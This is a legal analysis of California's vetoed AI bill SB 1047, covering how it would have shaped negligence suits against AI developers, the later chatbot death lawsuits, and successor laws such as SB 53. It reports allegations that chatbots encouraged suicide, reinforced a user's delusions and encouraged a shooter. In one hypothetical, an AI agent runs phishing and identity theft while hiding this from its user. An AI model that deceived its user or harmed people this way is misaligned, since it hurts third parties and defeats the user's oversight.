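SB 1047 gave injured people no private right of action, so they could not have sued under the bill itself. The California Legislature's final text gave a private remedy only to employees, who could ask a court for a temporary order if a developer silenced or punished them for reporting a danger. Victims of an AI-assisted attack would still have had to sue for ordinary negligence. But the bill would have changed what they could prove and how easily, which could have mattered more to a developer facing a large claim than the Attorney General's penalties.

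### Negligence per se

California courts presume that a person who broke a safety statute and hurt someone was careless. Lawyers call this rule negligence per se. The California Legislature's *Evidence Code section 669* sets four conditions for it:

- the defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation;
- the violation caused a death or an injury to a person or property;
- the injury came from the kind of event that the law was supposed to prevent;
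- the victim belonged to the class of people that the law was supposed to protect.

The jury normally decides the first two and the judge decides the others, according to the notes in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2025), a standard jury instruction. A victim who relies on the rule is still suing for negligence and uses the statute only to show how the defendant should have behaved, so the statute does not need to provide a private right of action.

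A 1971 case, *Vesely v. Sager*, is a close parallel. State law made it a crime to serve alcohol to an obviously drunk customer, but gave nobody the right to sue. The owner of a mountain lodge allegedly served a man until after five in the morning, knowing that he would have to drive down a mountain road. The man hit another car. The California Supreme Court let the other driver sue the owner and rely on the presumption, even though the owner wasn't driving. It also held that the law protected the general public. That holding would have helped victims of an attack on a power grid satisfy the fourth condition. Legislators overturned the result in 1978 and also protected social hosts, but they have passed no similar exception for AI.

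SB 1047 had no clause keeping it out of private suits, although California legislators had written such clauses before. The state's consumer privacy law contains one, and in 1971 legislators barred injured workers from using state workplace safety rules in negligence suits against companies other than their employers. In *Elsner v. Uveges* (2004), the California Supreme Court treated the 1971 bar as an exception to a long-standing rule and held that a 1999 amendment had ended it. This history weakens an objection developers would have raised, that judges should not let private claimants enforce the bill by another route because legislators chose the Attorney General as its only enforcer.

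The presumption would have helped victims much more with some of the bill's duties than with others. To show that a developer had broken a duty of reasonable care, a victim would already have had to prove carelessness, so the presumption would have added little. But if a developer broke a fixed duty, for example by skipping a $40 million misuse test that it had promised in its protocol, a court could have presumed that it was negligent even though the test would have prevented only $25 million of harm.

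The developer could try to rebut the presumption by proving that it did what a person of ordinary prudence "who desired to comply with the law" would have done. A company that knowingly broke its own promise to save money would struggle to prove this. According to the notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 420. Negligence per se*, the party claiming an excuse must prove it, and judges should not offer jurors the excuse of an attempt to comply unless there is evidence of one. The developer's better argument would be that courts do not adopt a statutory standard where it would impose liability without fault, a limit the Judicial Council also records.

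Many claims based on paperwork violations would have failed because a late incident report or a missing audit seldom causes an attack. But the rule could have helped victims considerably when a developer skipped a test. In 2016, a Court of Appeal held that once the claimant shows a violation and a substantial probability that it caused the injury, the defendant must prove that the violation did not cause it. Under the bill, the developer might therefore have had to show that the skipped test would have found nothing useful, whereas without it the victims have to show what the test would have found.

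The bill might have helped victims most on the question of duty, which in 2024 was the hardest part of a claim over someone else's crime. Breaking a statute does not always establish a duty to the person harmed. In *Ramirez v. Nelson* (2008), a worker trimming trees for homeowners died when his saw touched a power line. A criminal statute forbade such work close to the line, but the California Supreme Court held that the homeowners owed him no duty under it. Developers would similarly have argued that their duties under SB 1047 were owed only to the state. But the bill referred to "the developer's duty to take reasonable care" against critical harm, which explicitly included harm that a model only "materially enabled". A judge who was unsure whether developers had to guard against criminals would have had a strong reason to think the Legislature had decided that they did.

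### Protocols, audits and whistleblowers as evidence

A person who suspects a company of carelessness usually has to sue to force it to hand over internal documents. SB 1047 would have made much of that material public before any lawsuit, by requiring developers to publish the protocol and an annual audit report that listed any violations. The protocol would have had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. Developers could have redacted either document only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information.

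Victims could then have asked a court for the rest. The developer would have had to keep complete copies of both documents, and detailed records of its tests, for as long as the model was available and five years afterward. The bill exempted the Attorney General's copies of the protocol and audit from public records requests, but a judge could still have ordered the developer to produce its own. The yearly statement of compliance, which assessed the risk that the protocol would fail, could also have been used against the developer in court.

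The bill would have made employees' warnings harder to conceal. The Attorney General or the state's Labor Commissioner could have published a whistleblower's complaint, or a summary of it, after removing confidential and dangerous details. Developers would also have had to run an anonymous internal reporting system, keep each report and response for seven years, and share them at least quarterly with officers and directors who were not implicated. In California, a company generally owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the misconduct or approved it. These quarterly reports would have made it much harder for senior people to claim they never knew about a warning.

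A victim would not have won a case with these documents alone. A published complaint is hearsay if the victim offers it to prove the accusation, so the employee would probably have had to testify. Audits would also have helped careful companies, since a clean report from an independent auditor is good evidence of reasonable care.

The comparison with rivals could also have either helped or hurt a developer. It was one of the bill's four factors for judging reasonable care, and in a private suit it could have been evidence of industry custom. If four of five developers had published protocols that included the $20 million misuse test, the fifth would have had to explain to a jury why it left the test out. If none had, a developer that skipped the test could have cited the other four in its defense. Companies would therefore have had some reason to publish similar, modest protocols.

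Ramakrishnan warns that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. The bill might have discouraged them further by increasing the evidence victims could find, but it would also have required some investigation and disclosure. Developers could no longer have avoided creating evidence by doing no testing at all.

### Contracts and corporate structures

Section 22606(c)(1) would have voided any contract term that waived or obstructed liability for violating the bill, or that shifted the liability to someone else in exchange for using the developer's products. If a startup built a coding assistant on a large model, for example, the developer could not have enforced a standard term requiring the startup to repay any penalty the developer incurred. The developer could still have bought insurance, because an insurer does not take on the risk in exchange for access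 to the model.

Andreessen Horowitz had argued that contracts already governed most software use. Paragraph (1) would have limited those contracts, but only for liability "arising from a violation of this chapter", so it mainly protected the Attorney General's claims. If victims sued the same developer for ordinary negligence, the developer could have argued that their claim arose from negligence law and that the startup still had to reimburse the developer. Section 1668 of the Civil Code also restricts such terms, and has long prevented people from using a contract to exempt themselves from responsibility for breaking the law.

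Paragraph (2) concerned companies that separate risky work from most of their assets. A developer might train its model in a subsidiary with only $50 million in assets, so that a plaintiff who won a $600 million judgment could collect no more than $50 million. California judges can already disregard the separation if the companies have no real separate existence and respecting the separation would be unfair. The bill would have required courts to do so, and to hold the affiliated companies jointly liable, if the companies had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability and this would frustrate recovery under the bill.

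This rule would have helped the state more than victims, since it covered only recovery under section 22606. A victim suing for negligence would still have needed the older rule. But a company that merged its subsidiary's assets with its own to satisfy the bill would have had more money available to pay both the state and victims.

### Compliance as a defense

A legislature that imposes safety rules can also protect companies from lawsuits if they follow the rules. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that legislators are entitled to do this but urge caution, since courts otherwise treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. Section 22608 offered no such protection. It made the bill's duties "cumulative" with those under other laws and preserved every existing right and remedy.

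Section 22608 would mostly have confirmed the usual rule, but it would also have weakened an argument based on *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993). In that case, a child became severely ill after taking aspirin, and his mother, who read only Spanish, could not read the label's warning. Regulators required the warning only in English. The California Supreme Court adopted that requirement as the standard of care, and the family lost. A developer that had met every requirement of SB 1047 might have asked a court to treat the bill the same way. Section 22608 would have made it very difficult to argue that legislators intended the bill to be the limit of a developer's responsibility.

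The bill would have imposed new duties on developers. The least attractive part of the arrangement for them was that a breach could have counted against them in a private suit, while full compliance would have been only evidence in their favor.

### The skipped test, with and without the bill

Suppose the developer in the invented case skips the $20 million misuse test and the $1 billion attack happens. Injuries and wrecked equipment account for $600 million of the loss, and lost business income accounts for the rest. For the table, suppose also that, with the bill in force, the developer had promised the test in its protocol.

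| Question | Without the bill | With the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer owe the victims a duty? | Unsettled, because a criminal chose to attack | A strong argument that the Legislature had recognized one |
| Was it careless? | Experts argue over whether the test was worth its cost | The court could presume so |
| Did skipping the test cause the harm? | Probably: the test would have prevented about 25 of 30 such attacks | The same, perhaps with the burden on the developer |
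| What could victims learn before suing? | Whatever the developer, the press or former employees had disclosed | Also the published protocol and audit, and any complaint the state released |
| What could victims recover? | Up to $600 million | Up to $600 million |
| What could the state recover? | Little under general law | Up to $20 million in penalties, and possibly damages that include the lost income |

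The penalty is small compared with the private claims. If the bill raised the victims' chance of winning $600 million by even 3.4 percentage points, the developer's expected liability would rise by more than the largest first penalty. If their chance rose from 40% to 60%, the expected judgment would rise from $240 million to $360 million, an increase of six times that penalty. Those percentages are invented, but the bill's effect on duty and carelessness could plausibly have been that large. Lawyers would also have used the higher figure when negotiating a settlement. Wiener correctly argued that only the Attorney General could sue under the bill, but this understated what the bill could have cost a careless developer.

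If the protocol had never mentioned the test, victims would have lost the easiest way to establish the presumption. They would have had to argue that a reasonable protocol would have included the test, using rivals' protocols as evidence. The bill would have helped a developer that ran the test, fixed what it found and was attacked anyway in one respect, by giving it an audited record of its care.

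### The arguments sent to the governor

Opponents who wrote to Newsom did not discuss any of these routes in detail. On 12 September, Bobby Franklin, president of the National Venture Capital Association, wrote to ask for a veto. He said that "significant liability risks", high compliance costs and inconsistent regulation would harm the whole AI industry (NVCA, 2024), but did not explain which risks were new. The analysis above supports a better argument than the association made, at least for the few investors backing companies large enough to train a covered model.

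Members of Congress had raised more specific objections in August. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August, before the reasonable-care amendments. In the letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she objected that the bill would make the original developer "liable for a party misusing their technology downstream", and predicted that companies would stop releasing open models. She also complained that the liability provisions depended on safety guidance that did not yet exist. On 15 August she and seven other California Democrats in the House wrote to Newsom. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade group, and seven other organizations quoted the Democrats' view that it was "unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what end users do" in their own request for a veto.

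Reasonable care does not require complete control, so that last objection does not apply to the amended bill. Lofgren's point about downstream misuse was stronger, because courts had not settled whether developers were liable for it. But she described developers as liable for the misuse itself, without mentioning that they would be liable only if they had also broken a duty.

After the amendments, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, a House Democrat from Palo Alto, wrote to the speaker of the Assembly that they still opposed the bill (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). They argued that the science was immature, that companies would turn to closed development and that Congress should take the lead. They did not repeat the complaint about liability, and they praised the whistleblower protections and the new public reporting requirements, which were among the provisions that would have given injured people the most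 evidence.

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, answered the members' letters on 30 August in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (Lessig, 2024). He wrote that the bill created no liability simply because someone misused a model downstream, only an obligation to take reasonable care against critical harm. He accepted that open-source licenses could reasonably limit ordinary economic liability, but pointed out that they do not bind tort law, which he described as "independent of, but codified in important ways by" the bill.

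Lessig's phrase is accurate for the duties of reasonable care, but it covers less of the bill than he implied. It leaves out the fixed duties, and codifying an uncertain duty makes that duty easier to enforce. He also raised a practical point that opponents had overlooked. A company that builds a product on an unreasonably dangerous model could itself face tort liability, so it might prefer a model that can be shut down.

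Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has written about liability for harmful AI speech, opposed the bill for other reasons. In the Stanford Law School interview *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, he called the danger of rogue AI significantly overstated and doubted that the bill's benefits were worth the costs. He thought compliance would burden startups, and that open-source developers could not track changes to their code or ensure that an "off switch" worked. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so his worry about the off switch was largely misplaced. Lemley did not say whether tort law already imposed the same duty. If it did, his doubts about the benefits would apply mainly to the audits and other fixed requirements.

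### The veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to basic functions if a large system performed them. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

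Newsom did not mention negligence, tort law or liability, and he neither accepted nor rejected Wiener's claim that developers already owed reasonable care. But his first two objections were to features that negligence law does not have, since it applies to small models as well as large ones and a jury considers how and where the defendant used the model. His complaint about basic functions fits the audits and other fixed duties, which applied to every covered model. It fits the duties of reasonable care less well, because they required little where a model posed little risk of critical harm.

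Newsom also did not defend leaving the matter to tort law. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, called for safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors", and said a California-only approach might be warranted. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren praised the veto the day it was issued and repeated her call for empirical evidence and federal action, again without mentioning liability.

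In a statement from his office, Senator Wiener said that the veto left companies facing "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". This was in tension with his argument that summer that developers were already liable, though he may have meant only rules that apply before harm.

In October, Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, took up the question Newsom had left out. They concluded that the bill would mostly have clarified how to meet an existing standard, though they acknowledged that it would have broadened the state's authority. Without the bill, they wrote, developers would go on making "private judgment calls anticipating retrospective liability". They wanted later debates to focus on which standards and practices would satisfy the existing duty, rather than on whether to impose liability at all.

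## After the veto: negligence suits against AI developers

Senator Wiener's claim that developers were already liable was partly a prediction about how judges would rule. He made it in July 2024, before any family had sued a chatbot company over a death. The first such suit came that October, a few weeks after the veto, and many more followed. The results so far support him on the general duty of care, but they are much weaker evidence about liability for the catastrophes the bill was meant to prevent, because most of the people injured were using the chatbot themselves.

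### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after long exchanges with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Garcia sued the company that runs the app, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) lists product liability, negligence, wrongful death and unfair trade practices among her claims.

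The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. According to a summary on the website AI Standard of Care, the company argued that software is not a "product" and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred claims over a chatbot's words. In May 2025 Conway rejected both arguments, at least for the time being, and let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product insofar as Garcia's claims were about its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

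Conway's ruling on negligence matters more for the dispute over SB 1047. In Florida, anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk generally owes a duty of care to the people it endangers. Conway found that the complaint described such a risk from the app's release. She needed no AI statute to do so, as Wiener had predicted. She also refused to dismiss Google and the founders from the case. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represented Garcia, said that Google had allegedly given the app significant help while knowing of its dangers, and that the founders were personally involved in the product. Rulings like this would help victims when the company that harmed them is too small to pay.

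Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and her decision does not bind California judges. Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle, so no jury decided whether they had been careless. Developers could also use her distinction between design and ideas in their defense. If a model explained to someone how to make a pathogen, the developer could argue that the victims were objecting to the information rather than to the model's design.

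### Raine and the California suits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, a few months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he used, into about a week to release it before a rival's model. The alleged rush resembles the skipped test in the invented case, except that OpenAI would have saved time instead of money.

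The Raines plead both strict liability and negligence. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that, for strict liability, they argue ChatGPT was a defective product that did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. To prove negligence, they have to show what a careful company would have done differently.

Lawyers for other families filed seven more suits on 6 November 2025 and asked for one judge to handle all eight. OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, granted the request for twelve suits, since there were four more by then. The order also paused any challenges to the complaints until a coordinating judge took over, which delayed when a California judge would have to decide whether OpenAI owed these users a duty of care.

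According to the request attached to the order, all eight suits plead negligence, both in the design of ChatGPT and in the failure to warn about it, and all concern GPT-4o. The plaintiffs' lawyers said there was little appellate authority on harm from chatbots and expected to question at least 20 company employees and 15 experts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a law blog post, cautions that the request is a partisan account of the cases.

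Four of the eight also rely on negligence per se, citing a section of the Penal Code that makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. The families will have to persuade a judge that the section covers a company whose software produced the encouragement, and it will be difficult to argue that a company acted "deliberately" if it did not know about the conversation. A safety statute written for AI developers would be easier to use, but SB 1047 would not have helped these families. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and Wiener wrote that July that no released model had reached the bill's computing threshold. A single death also fell far short of the bill's definition of a critical harm.

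OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint in November 2025. It argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT, that its terms of use barred minors from using it without a parent's consent, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than a hundred times. In California an injured person's own carelessness usually reduces the damages but does not defeat the claim. The misuse argument would therefore have to show either that OpenAI could not have foreseen such use or that OpenAI's conduct did not cause the death. (Since January 2026 a California statute, AB 316, has also stopped developers from defending themselves by saying that the AI acted autonomously.)

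OpenAI could find a better argument about duty in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). A young man killed himself after receiving counseling from the pastors of his church, and his parents sued. The California Supreme Court held that counselors who are not therapists have no duty to prevent a suicide. The families can answer that the pastors in *Nally* had at most failed to prevent a death, whereas ChatGPT made matters worse. Whether a judge accepts that will depend on the transcripts and on whether the judge sees OpenAI as having created a danger, by releasing a chatbot that encourages vulnerable people, or as having failed to rescue someone, by not recognizing a user's distress.

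In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits that plead negligence and said it expected them to join the coordinated cases. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. The other two are by adults who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports another California suit, in which a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) described the families in San Francisco as still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

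### Rulings on carelessness

A Georgia judge has already considered whether an AI developer was careless, in a case where nobody was physically hurt. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. The judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because Walters had no evidence of negligence. OpenAI had shown that it led its industry in trying to reduce such errors, and the judge thought that holding a company liable merely for releasing a model it knew could make mistakes would amount to strict liability.

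This reasoning gives a lot of weight to industry custom. If other courts follow it, a developer that does as much as its rivals will be hard to sue successfully, even if all of them do too little. But Walters lost partly because he did not show what a more careful company would have done. In the hypothetical case, the victims could point to a specific $20 million test.

California juries may be less forgiving. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed a young user. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that the plaintiff's product liability claims never reached the jury, because the court had decided that social media platforms are not products. An earlier ruling in the same group of cases had allowed negligence claims to proceed, holding that neither the First Amendment nor the federal law protecting websites barred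 them. The defendants were not AI developers, but the verdict shows that a software company can lose a negligence case in California even where product liability does not apply.

### What the Gilead decision implies

In August 2026, the California Supreme Court refused in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* to hold a drug maker liable for delaying a safer HIV medicine. This is the most important California ruling on a manufacturer's duty since the veto. The justices wrote four opinions, according to At the Lectern's *Supreme Court finds no liability for delay in marketing alternative* (2026), and five of the seven joined the main one.

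The majority doubted that manufacturers owe a wider duty, though it did not rule one out. It wrote that decades of precedent had defined their duty as making and selling products free of defects. Even a negligence claim over a product requires proof that the carelessness made the product defective.

If a model is a product, its developer can cite *Gilead* to argue that its duty ends with a model free of defects, but people injured by a badly designed model can then sue without proving negligence. If a model is not a product, the developer escapes strict liability but loses the limit suggested in *Gilead* and owes the general duty in section 1714. In the invented case, the difference would probably be small, because the victims would say that the untested model lacked a safeguard that a safer design would have included, and a jury would weigh the danger against the cost. The limit would matter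 more for decisions about research, such as how quickly a company develops a safer successor to a model it already sells.

Justice Kelli Evans's dissent also made an argument very close to Wiener's. She thought the patients' claim would add little to drug makers' burden because, in theory, they had always owed a duty of care. The majority replied that this confused the general duty in section 1714 with an unprecedented theory of liability, and that neither Evans nor the patients had cited any case imposing such liability. A developer accused of enabling a catastrophe could make the same reply to a victim's claim. Wiener was right that section 1714 applies by default, but *Gilead* shows that this guarantees little when a claim is new.

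The majority also worried that companies might not run early studies of safer drugs if the results could become evidence against them. AI developers could make the same argument about safety tests. But the court did not change the law on ordinary claims of negligent design and marketing, and the victims in the hypothetical case would be suing over the model the company actually sold.

The connection between the company's choice and the injury was also much weaker in *Gilead*. Fewer than one in eight drugs that enter clinical trials win approval, and Gilead would have needed roughly $100 million and several more years to complete trials. In the invented case, the $20 million test would prevent most of the attacks, and no regulator has to approve the result. Commentators have read the decision narrowly for similar reasons. Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate”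 for Drug Manufacturers* (2026) says the court's reasoning depends heavily on the safer drug still being untested and unapproved.

Developers have more to gain from the court's discussion of other people's decisions. To decide how closely a company's conduct is connected to an injury, judges consider whether someone else's act was independent of the company's carelessness or resulted from it. A developer would argue that a criminal who attacks a power grid acts independently, and the victims would reply that a foreseeable crime does not excuse the company. *Gilead* does not settle that dispute, because everyone between the company and the patients in that case acted lawfully.

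### When the victim never used the chatbot

Two sets of suits come closer to the problem that SB 1047 addressed. *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, one of the twelve coordinated cases in San Francisco, concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusion that she was spying on him. In the other set, victims of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University say that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss one of the Florida suits. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

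OpenAI's second argument treats the case as a failure to rescue. California has recognized a duty to protect others in a few relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. OpenAI can argue that it is not a therapist and was not following the conversation. Florida law will govern the shooting cases, though, and under the rule that Conway applied in *Garcia*, a company that creates a foreseeable risk owes a duty to the people it endangers. The victims can rely on that rule to argue that the design of ChatGPT made the shooting more likely, a claim that does not depend on any duty to warn.

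These suits do not yet closely resemble the hypothetical case, in which a capable criminal uses a model to do something he could not otherwise have done.

| Feature of the $1 billion attack | Do the Adams and Florida State suits raise it? |
|---|---|
| The victims had no dealings with the developer | Yes |
| A user committed the crime | Yes |
| The model supplied a rare skill, such as how to break into a water system | No, the main allegation is that ChatGPT encouraged the killer |
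| Nobody had committed such a crime with a model before | Partly |
| Much of the loss is business income, which negligence law rarely covers | No |
| The damages might exceed what the developer can pay | No |
| The user had altered or stolen the model | No |

A win for the victims would help establish that a developer can owe a duty to someone whom a user attacks. It would not settle how much a developer must spend to guard against a crime that has never happened, or what happens when thousands of people sue at once. A win for OpenAI might be just as narrow. A judge could decide that nobody can predict which angry user will kill someone, and still find it foreseeable that someone will try to misuse a powerful hacking tool.

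State governments have mostly avoided these questions by suing on other grounds. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI, which Florida had already sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. Among other things, the states cite its unfulfilled promise to devote more of its computing power to safety research. California's Attorney General could already bring similar suits under the state's Unfair Competition Law, and those also don't reach companies that promise nothing.

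The October suits also cite the danger of AI agents committing computer crimes without their users' approval, and Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. Iowa's claim is closer to SB 1047 than anything in the San Francisco cases, because the bill covered models that acted with little human oversight. It also involves a state suing over a developer's testing, which SB 1047 would have expressly empowered California's Attorney General to do.

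### Is negligence the right starting point?

While the cases move slowly through the courts, legal scholars have been arguing about whether negligence law is a good fit for AI. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article is the most thorough defense of negligence. He writes that tort law will mostly govern the development of the most advanced models until legislators pass stronger rules. Most earlier scholars of AI liability preferred other rules, but he thinks the flexible negligence standard suits systems that can do almost anything.

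He does not think the existing version is good enough. He wants courts to extend the duty of care to financial and emotional injuries when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. This would help people defrauded by an AI agent, and perhaps some of the ChatGPT users who developed delusions but were not physically injured. He also wants judges to borrow the "malfunction" rule from product liability. Under that rule, when a new car's brakes fail on the first drive, a jury may infer a defect without knowing exactly what went wrong. He would similarly let a jury infer carelessness when a model acts like a criminal or clearly performs less safely than people are entitled to expect.

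These proposals weaken Wiener's claim, because if courts still need to extend the duty, existing law did not cover everyone a model might harm. But Ramakrishnan's extensions mainly concern the type of injury and the proof of carelessness, so they do not change the ordinary duty toward people who suffer physical injury.

He warns that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. This counts in favor of legislation like SB 1047, because the public depends heavily on developers to discover those risks. He calls liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". He wants the government or independent experts to check, before anyone is hurt, that developers are investigating and reducing risks. SB 1047's yearly audit would have been a modest step in that direction.

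Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, is more pessimistic about negligence. He argues that courts ask narrow questions about care. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have been safer for everyone else. Weil expects judges in AI cases to ask whether a company used well-established safety practices, not whether it should have built such a model at all. The ruling against Walters, which rested partly on how OpenAI compared with its industry, fits this prediction fairly well.

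Weil therefore prefers strict liability, especially for harm to strangers. Dissatisfied users can put pressure on a developer by switching products, but people who live near a power station have no such influence. Strict liability also doesn't require legislators to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is, because developers pay only for harm that happens. By this reasoning, most of the suits so far involve users, whom the market already partly protects.

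The disagreement between Weil and Ramakrishnan depends partly on who benefits from a model. Suppose the developer in the invented case has run the $20 million test and fixed the problems it found, and expects to earn another $3 million by releasing the model. A 0.5% chance of the $1 billion attack remains, an expected harm of $5 million. Under negligence law, the developer has taken reasonable care, so it releases the model and owes nothing if the attack happens. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $5 million to earn $3 million, so it would not release the model.

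If nobody else benefited from the model, strict liability would produce the better result, because the release would do $2 million more harm than good. But if users gained $10 million more from the model than they paid for it, the release would be worth $8 million overall, and strict liability would have prevented it. Ramakrishnan sees avoiding this loss as the advantage of negligence. Weil answers that worries about innovation are overstated, since a technology as valuable as people expect will still attract investment. That answer is convincing when developers can charge for most of the value they create, but weaker for models they give away.

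Dean Ball would give contracts a much larger role, so that developers and their customers could agree in advance who bears which losses. OpenAI has already relied on its terms of use against the Raines. But a minor in California can usually cancel a contract, and third parties have not agreed to one. Ball's separate 2025 proposal would protect developers from tort liability for customers' misuse of their models if the developers chose to be certified by private bodies under government supervision. Companies would have little reason to seek certification in exchange for that protection unless they thought they might otherwise be liable, so the proposal gives some support to Wiener's view of existing law.

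An example from Weil shows how these positions differ. Someone tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent does so by sending phishing emails and stealing people's identities. It hides what it is doing, so even a careful user would not notice. Weil helped draft a Rhode Island bill, Senate Bill 358, for cases like this.

| Approach | What the victim needs to show | Can a careful developer avoid paying? |
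|---|---|---|
| Negligence law as it stands | A specific precaution that would have prevented the theft; even then, the loss may be purely financial | Yes |
| Ramakrishnan's extended negligence | That the agent behaved much like a thief | Yes, if the jury finds that it was careful |
| Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358 | That a person who did the same would be liable, and that no user or company adapting the model intended or could have foreseen it | No |
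| Contract | A contract with the developer, which the victim does not have | Yes |

In this example nobody intended the theft, so the Rhode Island bill places the loss on the developer. The bill would do much less for people hurt by a deliberate attack, because the user who intended the harm would be liable instead. The broader strict liability that Weil argues for would cover them.

At the other extreme, Andreessen Horowitz's later guide to liability treats existing law, applied to careless users of AI, as largely sufficient. Separating users from makers does not help much in *Garcia* or *Raine*, where the company that made the chatbot also ran it and no careless business stood between it and the person who died. The distinction matters more when a developer sells a model to other companies or publishes the weights. There, the guide's approach would often leave victims able to sue only someone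 who cannot pay.

The American Law Institute, which publishes the restatement of tort law, is trying to find common ground. Its council approved a project on AI in October 2024, the month after the veto. The institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* describes the aim as finding principles "grounded in existing common-law tort doctrines" for deciding who is responsible for harm caused by AI. The list of participants begins with Mark Geistfeld of New York University and Ramakrishnan, and includes lawyers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, as well as Carolyn Kuhl, the Los Angeles judge who handled the social media cases.

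The project starts from the same premise as Wiener, that existing tort law applies to AI, but people disagree about how it applies. The principles will not bind any court, so a judge in San Francisco could adopt them, ignore them or rule before they are finished.

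## The later statutes: disclosure kept, the duty of care dropped

California and New York later passed laws on catastrophic harm from AI that require developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. None of these laws imposes a general duty to take reasonable care. Legislators thus kept several parts of SB 1047 that negligence law had never required, but dropped the duty that Wiener had described as existing law.

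### The governor's working group

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The final version, published in June 2025, covered transparency, incident reporting, outside evaluation and how to decide which developers the rules should apply to. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that the report contained no serious discussion of legal liability.

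The draft did at least include Wiener's premise, almost in passing, that where governance is underdeveloped, "oversight often defaults largely to the courts, which apply existing legal frameworks", with tort law as the example. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, thought the tone perhaps skeptical and asked the group to say more. They pointed out that the draft's strong support for insurance made little sense without liability, because a company that never expects to pay for harm has no reason to insure against it. They also compared transparency on its own to climate policy without a carbon price, since decades of clear science had not by themselves changed the incentives of fossil fuel companies.

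### SB 53

With his next bill, SB 53, Wiener set out to turn the group's recommendations into law, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier developers", which use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and puts its heaviest duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it approaches ten topics, including tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, cybersecurity and the use of outside evaluators. It must also follow the framework, review it every year and justify any material change within 30 days.

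The law sets no standard for how good the framework has to be, and it does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. The July 2025 version came a little closer to a ban. It would have required a developer whose release would pose a catastrophic risk to publish its reasons for going ahead, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the 16 July hearing, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 1047 would have banned the release if the risk was unreasonable.

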